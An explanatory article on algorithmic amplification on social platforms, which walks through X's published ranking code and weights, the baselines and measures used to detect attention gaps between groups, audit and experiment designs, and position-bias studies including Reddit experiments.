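# Algorithmic amplification on social platforms and attention gaps between groups

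## How social platforms choose what people see

Algorithmic amplification is the extra exposure that posts and accounts get from how a social platform ranks and recommends content. X, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube all carry far more new material than anyone could look at, so each uses software to pick and order a few items per visit. Most of this software uses engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that the viewer will like, reply, share, click or keep watching.

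People disagree about who gains from algorithmic amplification, even on a single platform. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a commentary from a German media research institute, recalls that many conservatives felt held back when Jack Dorsey ran X, then called Twitter, and that critics have since accused Elon Musk of increasing the reach of his own account and accounts close to him. Such disputes tend to conflate three claims, the first of which can be true even if the third is false: that attention is unequal, that it is unequal between groups, and that the ranking system caused the difference.

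### From post to screen

X is the best worked example because, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), it is the only major social network that has made any of its recommendation code public. X published code for its default feed, For You, in January 2026, extended it in May, and on 13 August added the numbers it uses to score posts.

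Suppose a user, Lena, opens X. The software first gathers candidate posts from two main sources. In-network posts come from accounts Lena follows, and X keeps recent ones in memory so that it can fetch them immediately. Out-of-network posts come from accounts she does not follow. According to the documentation of X's code (X, 2026), the system finds these using two neural networks. One turns Lena's profile and past behaviour into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for every post. The system multiplies Lena's list by each post's list entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. In a simplified example with two entries per list, Lena's list might be (0.8, 0.1). A post with the list (0.9, 0.2) then gets 0.74 and a post with (0.1, 0.9) gets 0.17, so the first is much more likely to reach the next stage, where posts are scored. Out-of-network posts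 that are not kept never receive that score, even if Lena would have liked them.

Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts Lena has already seen, and anything from accounts she has blocked or muted. The remaining posts go to Phoenix, a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) that uses her history of likes, replies and shares to estimate how she would respond to each one. Phoenix predicts each kind of response separately. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post whose writer traced the August code with the help of AI, counts about sixty predictions per post, including the chances of a like, a reply, a click on the author's profile, a block and a report.

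The next step turns these predictions into one score. For a viewer *v* and a post *p*:

score(*v*, *p*) = *w*₁ × P₁(*v*, *p*) + *w*₂ × P₂(*v*, *p*) + … + *w*ₙ × Pₙ(*v*, *p*)

Each *P* is the predicted probability that this viewer will take a particular action on this post, and each *w* is a weight the company chooses for that action. The weights are positive for actions the company wants and negative for signs of annoyance.

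Post A is a pleasant holiday photo, which Lena would probably like and scroll past. Post B is an argument about rents, which she is less likely to like and more likely to reply to. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are real ones from the August release, as Antipov (2026) reported them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* for a Russian security news site.

| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: contribution | Post B: probability | Post B: contribution |
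|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.0500 | 0.04 | 0.0200 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.02 | 0.1000 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.01 | 0.0100 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.0200 | 0.002 | 0.0400 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.001 | −0.0432 | 0.0025 | −0.1080 |
| **Score** | | | **0.0568** | | **0.0620** |

Post B ranks higher because of the reply term, even though Lena is two and a half times as likely to like Post A and less likely to dismiss it.

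These weights multiply the probabilities that a particular viewer will take each action, and the sum includes no count of past likes or reports. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, relayed the weights as points per action, and a mistaken claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes, because the weight on a report is −234 and the weight on a like is 0.5. X added a note to the code on 14 August to clarify that the weights apply to probabilities. According to X, as Antipov relays it, a report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so it would have little effect on the sum without a very large weight.

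Several adjustments follow the sum. The ones that matter most for groups are these:

- The system multiplies the score of an out-of-network post by 0.75. If Lena does not follow the author of Post B, its score drops to 0.0465 and the holiday photo goes first.
- Each further post by the same author counts for less. The first keeps its full score, the second 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%.
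- A small author can get a push. In August the code could lift one little-seen post, by someone with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed.

The software then ranks the candidates. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives the count as a few thousand before ranking, 50 after it, and 35 that reach Lena, because a final round of checks for spam, violence and similar content may remove some.

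The platform then logs whether and how she reacts. This record becomes part of the history that Phoenix uses on her next visit, and it supplies examples for training later versions of the model. Only posts that someone saw can produce these examples, which is one way early attention can lead to more.

### What the published code leaves out

The weights are easy to publish, but they go out of date. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, written about an earlier release, warned that platforms change them often. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who reads each release with an AI model, found five successive values for "not interested" between August and early December 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72. The weight on a like had risen to 0.708. With just those two changes in the table, Post A scores 0.0651 and Post B scores 0.0390, which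 reverses their order even though nothing about Lena or either post is different. Mick also reports that the push for small authors now covers accounts with up to 50,000 followers. These later figures rest on one person's reading.

For anyone studying differences between groups, what X has withheld matters more than what it has released. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August release, lists the gaps, which include the trained parameters of the live Phoenix model, the way X assembles each user's action history, and the store of who follows whom. X does supply a miniature Phoenix so that outsiders can run the whole sequence on their own machines, but this two-layer model's predictions are no guide to the full model's. An outsider can therefore multiply 0.04 by 0.5, as above, but cannot check where the 0.04 came from. If the live model predicted fewer replies to women's posts than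 to equally good posts by men, the formula would carry that difference into the ranking, and nobody could find it by reading the code.

The researchers Engadget interviewed after the January release complained that it did not offer the kind of transparency they needed. The August release addressed part of the complaint by adding the weights and filters. It did not resolve the part about predictions, which requires measuring what real or simulated users are shown.

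### Account suggestions

Platforms affect who gets seen in two ways, by ranking posts and by suggesting accounts to follow or befriend. Researchers call these suggestions link recommendation. On X, the "Who to follow" box is sixth in the feed. X's ranking formula also favours new connections by giving the predicted chance that a viewer will follow the author a weight of 4, eight times the August weight of a like.

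Unlike a like, a follow changes how the system treats everything the author posts afterwards, for as long as the follow lasts. Those posts arrive through the in-network source and no longer have to be selected by the similarity search. The author's original posts are not subject to the 0.75 multiplier. They also skip 26 visibility checks that apply only to strangers, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. If the two people follow each other, the weight on a predicted reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20.

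Post B shows how much this is worth. Keep every predicted probability exactly as it was in the table, with the August weights, and change only the relationship:

| Lena and the author of Post B | Score |
|---|---|
| Lena does not follow the author | 0.0465 |
| Lena follows the author | 0.0620 |
| They follow each other | 0.3620 |

The last score is nearly eight times the first, for the same words posted on the same day. In practice the gap would probably be wider, since people reply more to those they know and the model would have learned that. People who are suggested to other users, and accepted, therefore have an advantage on every later post. Many suggestion systems propose people who share contacts with the user. Since people tend to follow others who resemble them, which sociologists call homophily, these suggestions may be uneven across groups.

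### Exposure, groups and gaps

Exposure, also called visibility, is the number of times a platform shows a post or an account to users. Some studies weight it by position on the screen, because people look at the top of a list more than at the bottom. Engagement is what viewers do in response, such as liking a post. A post with 1,000 exposures and 30 likes has a like rate of 3%. Exposure and engagement are easy to confuse, partly because platforms tend to display likes more prominently than exposures. A post may have few likes because it bored a large audience or because few people saw it.

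A group is a set of accounts that share a characteristic, such as party, gender or race. When the platform has no record of who belongs to a group, researchers have to infer membership from a declared party or from names and photographs, and some of their assignments will be wrong.

An attention gap is the difference between the exposure a group receives and the exposure it would receive under a stated standard. The standard does a lot of work. Imagine a group with 20% of the accounts on a platform, 10% of all followers, and 12% of all exposure. Measured against its share of accounts, the group is 8 percentage points short. Measured against its share of followers, it is 2 points over. Both figures are correct, and two people who quote them at each other without naming the standard will get nowhere. (When the standard is another feed, such as one in time order, researchers call it a baseline.)

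Groups rarely start out equal. They often differ in their share of users, how many followers their members have, how often they post, and how readily the audience responds to them. The first three differences affect a group's exposure even when the platform doesn't rank posts. For example, a platform might have 1,000 accounts and show every post once to each of the author's followers. The majority group has 550 accounts, each with 110 followers and 1.1 posts a day. The minority has 450 accounts, each with 100 followers and one post a day. The majority then gets 550 × 110 × 1.1 = 66,550 exposures a day, and the minority gets 450 × 100 × 1 = 45,000. The majority has 55% of the accounts but gets just under 60% of the exposure.

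The fourth difference, audience response, has no effect in a feed like that one. It matters when the software ranks posts by predicted engagement, because the response rate is what Phoenix predicts. Ranking also changes how much the other three differences matter, weakening some and strengthening others. For example, X's discount for repeated posts by one author reduces the benefit of posting more, while its bonus for mutual follows increases the benefit of being well connected.

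### Unequal people and unequal groups

Attention on social platforms is very uneven between individuals, but that doesn't by itself show a gap between groups. In a simple example, Ana and Ben belong to one group, Chloe and Dev belong to another, and there are 100 exposures to divide among them. If Ana and Chloe get 50 each, attention is uneven between individuals but equal between the groups.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Ana and Ben's group | Chloe and Dev's group |
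|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 45 | 5 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Case 2 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Case 3 | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 90 | 10 |

In Case 1, some people get nine times as much as others, but the two groups are equal. In Case 2, individuals are much closer together, but the groups differ. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone receives the same) to nearly 1 (one person receives everything), is 0.4 in Case 1 and 0.1 in Case 2, so it is higher in the case with no gap between groups. Case 3 has the same Gini coefficient as Case 1 because it contains the same four numbers, assigned to different people.

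Case 3 also does not show that a ranking system did anything to Chloe and Dev. Ana and Ben may have posted nine times as often, or they may have been lucky. A lottery that ignored groups would give both large shares to the same group one time in three. On a platform where a few accounts get most of the attention, a few lucky accounts can noticeably change a whole group's total.

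## What amplification means and how it is measured

To separate the effect of ranking from that of posting habits, follower numbers and luck, researchers compare a group's exposure in the ranked feed with its exposure under a baseline. Amplification is the ratio between the two:

amplification = exposure under the ranking system ÷ exposure under the baseline

A ratio above 1 means the group gets more exposure than under the baseline, and a ratio below 1 means it gets less. Some studies subtract 1 and report the result as a percentage. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) reports a ratio of 1.5 as 50%, so 0% means no difference from the baseline.

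Suppose a group has 30% of the accounts on a platform. It would get 20% of the exposure in a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first, but it gets 24% in the ranked feed. Its amplification relative to the chronological baseline is 24 ÷ 20 = 1.2. Its exposure relative to its share of accounts is 24 ÷ 30 = 0.8, so the group is still under-represented. In the chronological feed, that ratio would be 20 ÷ 30, or about 0.67. Ranking multiplies it by 1.2, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

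Other baselines give different results for the same feed. Suppose also that the group writes 16% of all posts and 25% of the posts users say they want to see, and that it would get 22% of the exposure if the platform shuffled the posts it had selected for each user.

| Baseline | Group's share under the baseline | Amplification at 24% of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 20% | 1.20 |
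| Random order of selected posts | 22% | 1.09 |
| Share of accounts | 30% | 0.80 |
| Share of posts | 16% | 1.50 |
| What users say they want | 25% | 0.96 |

The result also depends on whether researchers compare shares or counts. If people see 1,000 posts in the chronological feed and 1,500 in the ranked one, the group's exposure goes from 200 to 360, a ratio of 1.8, and everyone else's goes from 800 to 1,140, a ratio of 1.43. Both sides gain in counts, but the group's share rises (a ratio of 1.2) and everyone else's falls (0.95). Huszár and colleagues compared how many users each party reached, and found amplification above 0% for every party. On a measure like that, a party's figure is weak evidence of bias unless it is compared with its rivals' figures.

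### What each baseline takes for granted

The chronological feed is the most common baseline, and users can switch to it on platforms that offer one. It gives more space to accounts that post often, so it isn't neutral. If Lena follows two people, one who posts nine times a day and one who posts once, nine out of ten posts in her chronological feed come from the first. Compared with that baseline, a ranked feed that shows the two more equally will appear to suppress the frequent poster.

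In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) fitted a model to five years of Italian public debate on Twitter and estimated that exposure grew with posting, but less than proportionally. If it grew with the square root, for example, an account that posted nine times as often as another would get three times the exposure, rather than the nine times it would get in a chronological feed. A group can therefore look amplified just because its members post rarely.

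Anyone who uses this baseline also accepts the follow lists as they are. If account suggestions or earlier rankings helped a group gain followers, that help raises its exposure in the chronological feed too and drops out of the ratio. Lum and Lazovich (2023), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm*, show how much this can hide. They simulated 100 accounts with interests drawn from the same distribution. The ranking system showed each user the posts closest to their own interests, except that it gave a few favoured accounts an unearned boost. Users followed each account they saw with a probability of 5%. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich measured the favoured accounts' amplification over the next five:

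- When the boost had been the same from the start, they measured no amplification, however large the boost was. The favoured accounts had already collected so many followers that a chronological feed would have shown them just as often.
- When the earlier rounds had been fair, a large boost gave the favoured accounts about four times their chronological exposure, and the measurement picked this up.
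- When the boost had been strong in the past and was now weak, the ratio fell below 1, and the favoured accounts looked like victims.

Real people don't follow accounts at random, as these users did, but the problem only requires that being seen leads to being followed.

How fair a random feed is depends largely on which posts are shuffled. Shuffling every post on the platform would give each group its share of posts, but shuffling only the candidates already selected for each user keeps any imbalance in that selection. *Random Isn't Always Fair*, a paper from Twitter by Bower, Lum and colleagues (2022), gives an example with ten viewers and ten authors. Each viewer has four candidate posts and looks only at the top one. The ranked feed gives every author one view. One author, J, is on all ten candidate lists, usually in last place. Shuffling gives J a one-in-four chance with each viewer,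 or 2.5 expected views, while six other authors drop to 0.75. Against this baseline, the ranked feed "reduces" J's views to 0.4 times the shuffled level and "amplifies" those of the other six to 1.33 times, although it gives all ten the same number of views. According to Bower and colleagues, such lists can arise when a platform fills up short ones with popular accounts.

Random recommendations can amplify content when amplification is measured against each user's own history. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) used this baseline for material with content warnings. On one dataset, a random recommender exceeded the baseline by more than any other system tested, because it didn't account for many users having avoided such material.

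A group's share of accounts is easier to use because it requires no alternative feed. But it counts an account that never posts the same as one that posts daily, so the resulting gap combines the effect of ranking with everything else that affects exposure. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court (2025)* narrows the comparison to the accounts each participant follows. If 40% of those lean left, one would expect 40% of appearances in the feed to come from left-leaning accounts. This adjusts for whom people chose to follow, but not for how often those accounts post.

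Comparing a group's share of exposure with its share of posts does adjust for how much it posts, but it also means a group can lower its own amplification by spamming, as Stray and colleagues (2024) point out in their review *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*. Suppose a group writes 100 of 1,000 posts and gets 10% of the exposure, for a ratio of 1. If it then adds 400 junk posts and its share of exposure rises to 15%, its amplification still falls to 0.42, because it now writes 500 of 1,400 posts, or 36%.

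Asking users which posts they want to see gives more detail than looking at whom they follow. Someone may follow a colleague for work news but have no interest in their posts about football. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked 806 Twitter users about the first ten posts in their ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts they followed, then built a third feed from the posts each user valued most. This third feed drew only on the other two, so researchers cannot use it as a baseline to detect a group missing from both. It also isn't neutral between groups. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's ranked feed, but possibly more posts that agreed with the reader's politics. If readers undervalue a group's posts because of who wrote them, the baseline will include that prejudice.

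Some audits use other users as the baseline. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) compared the X feeds of left-leaning and right-leaning test accounts with those of politically balanced ones. This method can detect personalisation, but it would miss a boost that X gave a politician equally for everybody. Its amplification ratio also adds 1 to both exposures, which prevents division by zero but shrinks the ratios of rarely seen accounts. For example, an account that appears twice per 1,000 posts in left-leaning feeds and once in balanced feeds gets a ratio of (2 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1) = 1.5, or 50% amplification, where the plain ratio would give 100%.

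### Whether amplification is well defined

In a 2024 review, Stray and colleagues object that many definitions of "amplification", a word used in several proposed laws, cover any display of a post. A feed has limited room, so showing more of one kind of post means showing less of another. If amplifying extreme posts means promoting them at the expense of moderate ones, a platform does so whenever it shows an extreme post instead of an available moderate one.

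Naming a baseline avoids this problem, but the reviewers consider a chronological baseline plausible mainly for a platform like Twitter, which started with a chronological feed. YouTube, Netflix and Spotify have no natural equivalent. A list of every YouTube video in order of upload would be useless to almost anyone. The reviewers conclude that amplification is "not a well-defined measure for most recommender systems".

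*Making Amplification Measurable* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) replies to the review, which also had Jonathan Stray as lead author. It accepts that no baseline is neutral and proposes measuring "relative algorithmic amplification", the change in distribution under one algorithm compared with another while user behaviour stays constant. On YouTube, the other algorithm could be an earlier version of the recommender. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani ask researchers to specify the content, baseline and time period, to count impressions (times seen) instead of likes, and to separate the algorithm's effect from that of users.

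This lets a platform or regulator use amplification to compare two feeds when choosing between them. But it also means that nobody can say a platform "amplifies" a group without saying which feed it is being compared with. The reply also acknowledges that its approach doesn't make it easy to hold user behaviour constant. When a feed changes, people learn what does well in it and post accordingly, and in some experiments they took three to six months to adapt. The same two feeds could therefore give one ratio after two weeks and another after a year.

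Lum and Lazovich suggest dropping the baseline when the concern is differences between groups. Researchers would instead compare the groups' exposure directly and separately check whether readers are satisfied with what they see. This removes the problem of inherited followers, but it can only show that a gap exists. To attribute the gap to ranking, researchers still have to try at least two systems and compare the results.

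### Measures of a gap between groups

Suppose ten accounts divide 100 exposures. From first place to last they get 30, 20, 14, 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 2. Three of the accounts belong to a minority, which again has 30% of accounts and 24% of exposure. The minority accounts can get that total from different sets of places, for example 3, 5 and 10 (14 + 8 + 2) or 2, 9 and 10 (20 + 2 + 2).

| Measure | Minority in places 3, 5, 10 | Minority in places 2, 9, 10 |
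|---|---|---|
| Exposure ratio, minority to majority | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Minority share of the top 2 | 0% | 50% |
| Minority share of the top 5 | 40% | 20% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Mean error across all cutoffs | −6.3 points | −7.6 points |

The exposure ratio divides the average exposure per minority account (24 ÷ 3 = 8) by the average per majority account (76 ÷ 7 = 10.9). It is easy to interpret, but it doesn't show how exposure is spread within each group.

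The minority's share of the top *k* places depends heavily on *k*. In the first order, the minority is absent from the top two and over-represented in the top five, while in the second it is over-represented in the top two and under-represented in the top five. A researcher who picks *k* after seeing the data can make either order appear to favor the minority or to disadvantage it.

For the Gini coefficient, sort the *n* exposures from smallest to largest and call them *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. Then:

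Gini = Σ (2*i* − *n* − 1) *x*ᵢ ÷ (*n* Σ *x*ᵢ)

Here that gives 450 ÷ (10 × 100) = 0.45 for both orders, since the formula contains no group labels.

In *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (2021), Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues average over many values of *k* instead of choosing one. At each cutoff they subtract the minority's share of all accounts from its share of the accounts above the cutoff. In the first order, these errors are −30, −30 and +3.3 percentage points for the top one, two and three accounts, and the average over all ten cutoffs is −6.3. They count a ranking as fair if its mean error is within 5 points of zero, a limit they call arbitrary, and both orders fall outside it. A mean near zero can be misleading, since a group that is overrepresented by 20 points at half the cutoffs and underrepresented by 20 points at the rest has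 a mean error of zero.

Platforms often don't know their users' gender or race, so the Gini coefficient would be useful if it could substitute for a group measure. Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, tested this with about 175,000 American Twitter users whose accounts other researchers had matched to voter records. For each day of 2021, they calculated the inequality between individuals and the average gap between groups. The two measures had correlations of up to 0.61 for gender, race and age, but for political view the correlation was low and not statistically significant. They counted likes and retweets because exposure figures weren't public, so the result concerns engagement. Part of the correlation may also be mechanical, because one viral post both raises the Gini coefficient and moves the poster's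 group away from the others.

A group's combined amplification can differ from the average amplification of its members. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and every politician reaches 10 users in the chronological feed and 20 in the ranked one, an amplification ratio of 2. Party A's politicians reach the same 10 users in the chronological feed and two separate sets of 20 in the ranked feed, so the party's combined reach goes from 10 to 40, a ratio of 4. Party B's politicians reach separate sets of 10 users in the chronological feed and the same 20 in the ranked feed, so the party's combined reach stays at 20, a ratio of 1. This can only happen when researchers count people reached, as Huszár and colleagues did. If they counted views, both parties would have a ratio of 2. Huszár and colleagues got different results for whole parties and for individual politicians, and Tech Policy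 Press' *What Will Amplification Mean in Court* uses their study to warn that such choices can influence findings.

How heavily a measure weights position can also reverse a result. Sun, Liu and Waxman (2024), in *A dynamical measure of algorithmically infused visibility*, studied lists of trending topics on the Chinese platform Weibo. In their measure, each minute at rank *R* counts as 1 ÷ *R*ᴰ, where the researcher chooses *D*. Suppose one topic spends 60 minutes in tenth place and another spends 20 minutes in first. The tenth-place topic scores higher if *D* is 0 (60 to 20) but lower if *D* is 1 (6 to 20). A comparison between two groups can reverse in the same way if one group appears often but low on the list.

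### Which study designs can show that ranking caused a gap

| Design | What researchers compare | What they can attribute to the algorithm | What they cannot separate or know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | Users assigned to different feeds by lot | The difference between the feeds for those users | Effects that spread between the two sets of users |
| Paired feeds from a browser extension | Two feeds for one person at one moment | Which posts ranking adds or removes | Past ranking's effect on whom the person follows |
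| Sock-puppet audit | Automated accounts with controlled behaviour | The response to the behaviour or profile detail they vary | Whether real users would get the same results |
| Matched identical posts | The same post from authors who differ in one trait | A difference that appears before anyone has reacted | Later ranking and audience response |
| Simulation | One artificial population under several rules | Any difference, within the model | Whether a real platform works the same way |

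Randomised experiments provide the strongest evidence, but usually only the platform can run them. When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological feed, and Huszár and colleagues compared them with a 4% sample of the rest. Users with the chronological feed still saw posts that others had found in a ranked feed and retweeted. This made the two groups more alike, so Huszár and colleagues think their figures are probably too low. The ranked feed both reordered posts and added some from strangers, so the overall ratio does not show which change helped a party. The experiment also could not show what would happen if everyone switched, because users were writing for a platform on which nearly all readers had the ranked feed.

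Outsiders can collect paired feeds if the platform offers a suitable alternative to its ranked feed. Milli and colleagues' participants installed a Chrome extension that recorded their ranked feed and hid it during collection, while the researchers requested the newest posts from the accounts each participant followed. Each person's two feeds were compared with each other, so differences between people could not explain the result. The participants were American crowd workers who followed at least 50 accounts, so other users might get different ratios. Data from an extension that records only one feed is much weaker evidence, because a user may see a group's posts often simply by seeking them out.

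Sock-puppet audits replace those users with automated accounts. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 of them on X for 24 days after the 2024 US election. On each account, a language model played one of 14 characters and decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Every character had 80 accounts in four versions, one standard and three that each changed one detail (age, gender or location). Because all four versions had the same instructions, a systematic difference in what they saw would come from X's response to that detail. Changing a detail made little difference on average across all characters, but the effects on individual characters went in different directions, which an audit with only one kind of user could miss.

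That study varied the viewer's gender, so it can reveal whether X shows women different posts, but not whether X shows posts by women to fewer people. To test the second question, researchers would need matched posts, published at the same time by accounts that have similar followers and differ only in the author's apparent gender. If the woman's posts get 900 views each and the man's get 1,000, the ratio is 0.9. The ranking system may have responded to her name or profile, or the first viewers may have liked her posts less and the system then showed them to fewer people. Recording exposure before anyone has reacted would help distinguish these explanations. Matched posts also show real people invented material. Morosini and colleagues limited their effect on other users by having their accounts react to posts without writing any.

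Simulations avoid these problems because researchers control every part of them. Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, simulated 1,000 users for 60 days under seven feeds, ten times for each of two kinds of network. They compared feeds that draw on the whole platform with a chronological feed of all posts, and feeds that favour followed accounts with a chronological feed that also favours them. This separates the effect of ranking from that of the follower network. They could also see which posts were available but never shown, which outside auditors of real platforms usually cannot. However, the simulated users picked posts from their feed at random, so the model does not include an audience that prefers one group's posts.

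Fitting a simulation to real data helps, but it doesn't remove the simulation's errors or its reliance on assumptions. Pisani and colleagues' model tracked monthly changes in Italian Twitter users' retweeting well (a correlation of 0.86 with the real figures), but it tracked changes in audience division less well (0.61). It also overstated how divided audiences were. Audiences became less divided when the researchers simulated a switch to a chronological feed, but that result depends on their assumption that exposure in such a feed is proportional to how much each account posts.

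## Why a small difference in score becomes a large difference in exposure

A ranking system orders items by score, and an item's place in the list affects how much exposure it gets. A small difference in score between groups can therefore become a large difference in exposure, even if the scores are accurate, no viewer is prejudiced and earlier attention has no effect on the ranking. One reason is position bias, which means that people look at and act on items near the top of a list more than items further down, regardless of what the items are. Another is that a feed only has room for some of the candidates, and the rest get no exposure.

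### Six applicants in a list

In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) imagine a website that ranks six applicants for a software engineering job. An applicant's score is the share of employers who would consider them relevant. The three men score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women score 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. To estimate exposure, Singh and Joachims give each position a weight of 1 ÷ log₂(1 + rank), a convention in research on search engines.

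| Rank | Applicant | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 1 ÷ log₂ 2 = 1.000 |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 1 ÷ log₂ 3 = 0.631 |
| 3 | Man | 0.78 | 1 ÷ log₂ 4 = 0.500 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.77 | 1 ÷ log₂ 5 = 0.431 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.76 | 1 ÷ log₂ 6 = 0.387 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.75 | 1 ÷ log₂ 7 = 0.356 |

The men's average exposure is (1.000 + 0.631 + 0.500) ÷ 3 = 0.71, and the women's is (0.431 + 0.387 + 0.356) ÷ 3 = 0.39. The women's average score is about 4% lower than the men's, but they get 45% less exposure. (Singh and Joachims write 30%, but their weights give 45%, which also fits a ratio they report later.)

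Sorting keeps the order of the scores and discards the distances between them. The women would get an exposure of 0.39 whether they trailed by a millionth of a point or scored close to zero. The source of the difference doesn't affect the ranking either. Singh and Joachims point out that the 0.03 could come from 3% of employers being biased against women, in which case the ranking would turn a small prejudice into a large loss of exposure.

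The gap in exposure depends on how large the difference in average score is compared with the spread of scores within each group. In the example, the two groups' scores do not overlap. The difference of 0.03 is small on a scale from 0 to 1, but it is three times the standard deviation of 0.01 within each group (a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average). If the men instead scored 0.95, 0.79 and 0.63, and the women 0.92, 0.76 and 0.60, the averages would still be 0.79 and 0.76, but men and women would alternate in the list. The men's average exposure would be 0.63 and the women's 0.47, so the women's shortfall would drop from 45% to 25%.

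It also matters that every employer sees the same list. If the website ranked applicants separately for each employer, a woman would come first on some lists and last on others, and the average exposure of men and women would probably be closer. Most social feeds are personalised in this way, but lists of trending posts often aren't.

### How much position matters

The 45% also depends on the weights, and real position bias can be steeper or shallower. Jeunen (2023), in *A Probabilistic Position Bias Model for Short-Video Recommendation Feeds*, tested the conventional weights on a million sessions from a social media platform that had randomly moved some posts. Each post filled most of a phone screen, so the platform could tell how far people had scrolled. Jeunen found that the conventional weights fall too slowly for such a feed. His model allows for steeper curves, including a weight of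 1 ÷ rank, which would give the women in the example 66% less exposure than the men.

The size of the position effect varies by setting. Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, paid people to read lists of science stories and vote for the ones they found interesting. When the order was random, the top story got about five times as much attention as a story lower in the list. Votes were also spread more unequally across stories when everyone saw the same fixed order than when each person saw a random order. Earlier votes could not change the fixed order, so position alone caused the added inequality.

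Chronological feeds have position bias too. In *Paper Skygest*, Greenwood and Garg (2026) describe a feed they run on the social network Bluesky, which shows each user research posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. Users were four times as likely to like a post that had appeared first as one that had never appeared higher than fifth. Because the feed orders posts by time, the difference can't come from an algorithm placing the most appealing posts first. But some users may have opened the feed to respond to a friend's new post, and Greenwood and Garg note that only a randomised trial could rule this out. If most of the difference comes from position, a chronological feed favours people who post just before their followers look.

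### The Reddit experiment

In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment on r/popular, Reddit's feed of trending posts. They showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the feed with three different sets of ten posts, and asked them to pick one to three posts from each set that they would like to read more about.

The researchers rotated the order of the posts. One version of a set ran from post 1 to post 10, the next started with post 2 and ended with post 1, and so on. Every post therefore appeared in every position, nearly always between the same two neighbours. Keeping the same neighbours matters because a dull post may look better next to an even duller one. Some participants saw the numbers of upvotes and comments, and others saw the same posts without them.

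A post in places 6 to 10 had roughly 40% lower odds of being picked than the same post in first place. Odds are the chance that a post is picked divided by the chance that it isn't, so 40% lower odds means a drop in picks of less than 40%. Participants picked the top post on 628 of 1,755 screens (36%) and the average post in places 6 to 10 on 23%, which is about a third fewer picks.

Only 27 of the 585 participants named a post's position as a reason for their choices, while 550 named its content. Showing upvotes and comments made no detectable difference, perhaps because most of the posts already had tens of thousands of upvotes.

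Participants also rated posts for personal relevance, quality, and whether they seemed exaggerated or misleading. Rank had no detectable effect on any of these ratings, even though people were more likely to pick a post at the top. A group whose posts usually appear lower down would therefore lose readers even if those who do read the posts like them just as much. The evidence on ratings is weaker than the evidence on picks, though, because participants rated each post in a pop-up window, which may have made them forget where it had been.

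The number of picks at each rank can also replace the conventional weights in the example with six applicants. The last row of this table uses those numbers as a stand-in for attention, scaled so that first place equals 1.

| Weights | Average for ranks 1–3 | Average for ranks 4–6 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ÷ log₂(1 + rank) | 0.71 | 0.39 | 45% |
| 1 ÷ rank | 0.61 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Picks in the Reddit experiment | 0.87 | 0.79 | 9% |

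With the Reddit figures, the women would get only 9% less attention than the men. The experiment probably understates position bias on a real feed, because participants saw a short page and had to choose something from it. Half of them spent 55 seconds or more on ten posts. Someone scrolling on a phone may never reach the sixth post. Still, the table shows that a figure like 45% depends on an assumption about how people read, and researchers should measure how people read on the platform they are studying.

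### Further down the list

The experiment covered only ten places. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, an observational audit by Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025), recorded the top 100 posts on r/popular every two minutes for about eleven months in 2022 and 2023. The researchers then analysed a random sample of 10,000 posts, which appeared in the recordings about 1.5 million times. They estimated how many new comments a post at each rank received in the next two minutes, after adjusting for its age, existing comments, recent votes and several other features.

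The rate of new comments, excluding toxic comments and those that moderators had removed, fell fairly steadily from rank 2 to rank 80 and then dropped sharply. This suggests that the rate differs much less within the top ten than between the top and bottom of a long list.

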